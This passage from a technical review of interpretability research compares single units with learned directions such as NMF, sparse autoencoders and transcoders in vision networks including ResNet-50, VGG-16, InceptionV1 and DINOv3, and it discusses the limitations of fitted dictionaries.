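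A readable direction is of little interest if the network doesn't use it. Colin and colleagues estimated the importance of each direction and unit by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the network's output. By this estimate, directions mattered about as much as their matching units in ResNet-50 and slightly more in VGG-16. The gradient reflects only the effect of small changes, so this is weaker evidence than removing the directions and measuring how much performance drops.

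#### The difference between ResNet-50 and VGG-16

The two networks looked equally readable when tested on single units, at 76.2% and 77.1%, but ResNet-50 was ahead by 3.6 percentage points when tested on directions. Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50's features are spread over more units, so tests of single units put it at a disadvantage.

They measured the spread with an alignment score:

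alignment = (√p − sum of weights ÷ length) ÷ (√p − 1)

In this formula, p is the number of units in the layer. The score is 1 for a direction that lies along a single unit and 0 for one with equal weights on all units. The average was 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in VGG-16. In a layer of 256 units, a direction with equal weights on 100 units would score 0.40, and one with equal weights on about 86 would score 0.45. The directions are therefore spread over many units in both networks, and over only somewhat more in ResNet-50.

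Colin and colleagues first took the lower score as a sign of more superposition. In the abstract of the 2026 journal version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, they say only that it is consistent with "potentially more superposed representations". The weaker wording is better, because rotation alone can spread features over many units.

Batch normalization might contribute to the difference. ResNet-50 has it and the original VGG-16 doesn't, and Zhou and colleagues suspected in 2017 that it lets features rotate away from the units more easily during training. But batch normalization rescales each unit separately without mixing them, and the two networks differ in many other ways.

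The ranking of the networks is the least certain result. The reported p-value of 0.016 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. Because the study compared only two networks, it can show that the choice of units or directions affects a comparison, but it provides little evidence about which kinds of network are easier to read.

The advantage of directions over units is better supported, though part of it may come from how the experiment selected images. NMF groups images with similar activations, and such images often look alike. The experiment did not include an untrained network for comparison, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from this grouping alone. It also used only strongly activating images, and it fitted directions to each unit's top images rather than to the whole layer.

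#### An automated comparison in a newer network

Zhou and colleagues, who proposed the distributional view of visualization in 2026, ran a small pilot comparing 100 randomly chosen units with 100 directions learned by a transcoder, a variant of a sparse autoencoder. All the units and directions came from one layer of a convolutional DINOv3 model. For each one, the diffusion method generated four images, and the language model GPT-5.4 rated from 1 to 4 how clearly the images showed a shared concept.

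| | Mean rating | Rated 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 2.24 | 28% |
| Learned directions | 2.90 | 74% |

The gap is large and goes in the same direction as the human results, but no person rated these images. In the group's main study, GPT-5.4's average rating for this image generator was 2.90, close to the four human raters' average of 2.92. This is somewhat reassuring, although the individual human averages ranged from 2.31 to 3.57. The pilot also used only one layer and only generated images. A unit that responds to several things might give a confusing set of four images even if each response would be clear in photographs.

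Tests based on strong responses may understate the advantage of learned directions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that, in language models, units score about as well as transcoder directions on their top activations but noticeably worse when the examples come from the whole activation range. It also finds that many transcoder directions correspond closely to single units, so replacing every unit with a learned direction would often change little.

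### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

Gorton's 2024 work applied autoencoders to the network whose units researchers had studied most closely. She recorded activations at ten positions per ImageNet image and trained on about 5 billion activation vectors, counting repeats. Most positions, such as plain backgrounds, produce small activations, so she sampled positions with large activations more often. The autoencoders had two directions per unit in conv2d0, four in conv2d1 and conv2d2, and eight in the parts of mixed3a and mixed3b that she studied.

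To read a direction, she divided its activation range into ten equal intervals and looked at random examples from each. This guards against labels that fit only the patches with the highest activations.

Unit 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a general boundary direction and a fur-specific one, both with the same orientation. Unit 359 responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder mostly split it into three directions, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both.

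Gorton suspected that the double-curve direction was an error by the autoencoder. When she trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties, the double-curve direction weakened and the two single-curve directions strengthened. This supports her suspicion, but it also means that what the unit appears to contain depends on the strength of the penalty, λ. A consistent trend across three settings is better evidence than a result from one, but it doesn't identify a correct setting.

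To save computation, Gorton first trained her autoencoders on units of only one kernel size in each mixed layer, 3×3 in mixed3a and 5×5 in mixed3b. She expected each feature to stay within the kernel size that suited it best. A later run on all of mixed3b showed that many features spread across kernel sizes, and even the most concentrated had only about 80% of its positive weight on the 5×5 units. The curve directions were among the most concentrated, so her results for them still hold, but the restricted autoencoders could have missed other features.

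She then took a preliminary look at mixed5b, where most directions are spread across kernel sizes. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) addresses the same question and reports examples of superposition across layers. It concludes that an overview of the whole network needs more work, such as automated labelling. Nobody has yet surveyed InceptionV1's learned directions the way the 2020 survey covered its early units.

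### Splitting one mixed unit

Cats and cars probably activate unit 55 in mixed4e through different units in the previous layer. Some methods use such differences to separate a unit's responses, so a researcher who wants to understand only this unit doesn't need a dictionary for the whole layer.

PURE, which Dreyer and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates how much each earlier unit contributed to a unit's response to each of its top images. It then groups the images by these contributions and treats each group as a separate "virtual" unit. Suppose earlier units X and Y contribute 8 and 1 for one image, 7 and 2 for another, and 0 and 9 for a third. PURE puts the first two images in one group and the third in another, even though the unit's total response to each is 9.

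Hesse and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of difference to change the network. They divide a mixed unit's incoming connections among several new units, each meant to respond to one concept. A researcher can then visualise or ablate each new unit directly, whereas PURE's groups mainly help explain the original unit.

Neither approach can separate two concepts that reach the unit through the same earlier units. As in multifaceted visualization, asking for two groups produces two even when the unit has only one role. It helps to check whether the groups remain distinct on new images.

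### What a fitted dictionary can get wrong

#### The number of directions is a choice

The size of a dictionary is not a count of the network's features. Curves can have any orientation, for example, so a dictionary could cover them with 10 directions spaced 36 degrees apart or 40 spaced 9 degrees apart.

Training adds more variation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists directions that never activate (dead directions), duplicate directions, single features split into several, and differences between runs that start from different random weights. Colin and colleagues preferred NMF partly because it is less sensitive to training settings and because autoencoders can learn negative weights that match nothing a ReLU layer produces. An NMF dictionary still depends on the images and the number of directions.

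High overlap between directions is a rough sign of duplicates. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) measures this overlap as coherence, which is high when some directions are nearly the same. Training the network twice and counting how many directions have a close match in the other run would test stability more directly.

#### Part of the activity is missing

A dictionary explains only the activity it reconstructs. Zhou and colleagues trained their DINOv3 transcoder until it explained 85% of the variance, leaving 15% unexplained. That remainder may include features the network uses, as well as noise. A feature that appears at strength 1 in 0.1% of positions has a variance of about 0.001, so leaving it out hardly affects the reconstruction, even if the network depends on it for one category.

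A better test of a layer's autoencoder is to feed the rebuilt activations into the rest of the network and measure how much accuracy falls. A large fall would mean the dictionary misses something the network uses, even if its directions are easy to read.

#### Relations between directions disappear

Ivanov and colleagues object that a list of directions leaves out how they are arranged. They imagine a network that represents rock, paper and scissors as a triangle in one plane, and heads and tails at opposite ends of a perpendicular line. A dictionary would return five directions without showing that they form two groups. Likewise, a list of 40 curve directions wouldn't show that they form a circle. A researcher can recover some of the arrangement by calculating the angles between directions, so the objection applies mostly to reading them one at a time.

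#### Readable directions without superposition

Success with a dictionary does not prove superposition, although it is sometimes taken as proof, because a suitable dictionary can also recover perpendicular features that are merely rotated away from the units. Klindt and colleagues found readable directions even in an untrained network, so fitting the same kind of dictionary to an untrained copy of the network under study provides a useful comparison.

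### Choosing between units and directions

| Purpose | What to read | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| A first look at a layer, especially an early one | High-variance units | Weights where possible, and responses across the whole range |
| Summarising most of a layer's variation with few axes | Principal components | Whether each axis has a meaning at all |
| Explaining one unit that seems mixed | NMF on its top images, or a splitting method | Whether the parts stay distinct on new images |
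| Listing as many of a layer's features as possible | A sparse autoencoder | A second training run and accuracy with rebuilt activations |
| Comparing how readable two networks are | Units and learned directions | Whether the ranking is the same for both |

It makes sense to start with single units because they require no fitting and anyone with the same network can examine the same ones. If a high-variance unit passes the tests of its label, a dictionary would add little. If it fails, running NMF on its top 300 images may be enough to separate its roles, and takes far less computation than training an autoencoder on billions of vectors.

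If a layer already has a dictionary of directions, a researcher can check how closely each high-variance unit matches one of them. A unit's share of a direction is its squared weight divided by the sum of all the direction's squared weights. For a direction with weights 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the largest share is 0.81 ÷ 0.99, or 82%, so that unit approximates the direction fairly well. If no unit's share exceeds 10%, the patches that most strongly activate the direction itself are more informative than any single unit's top patches.
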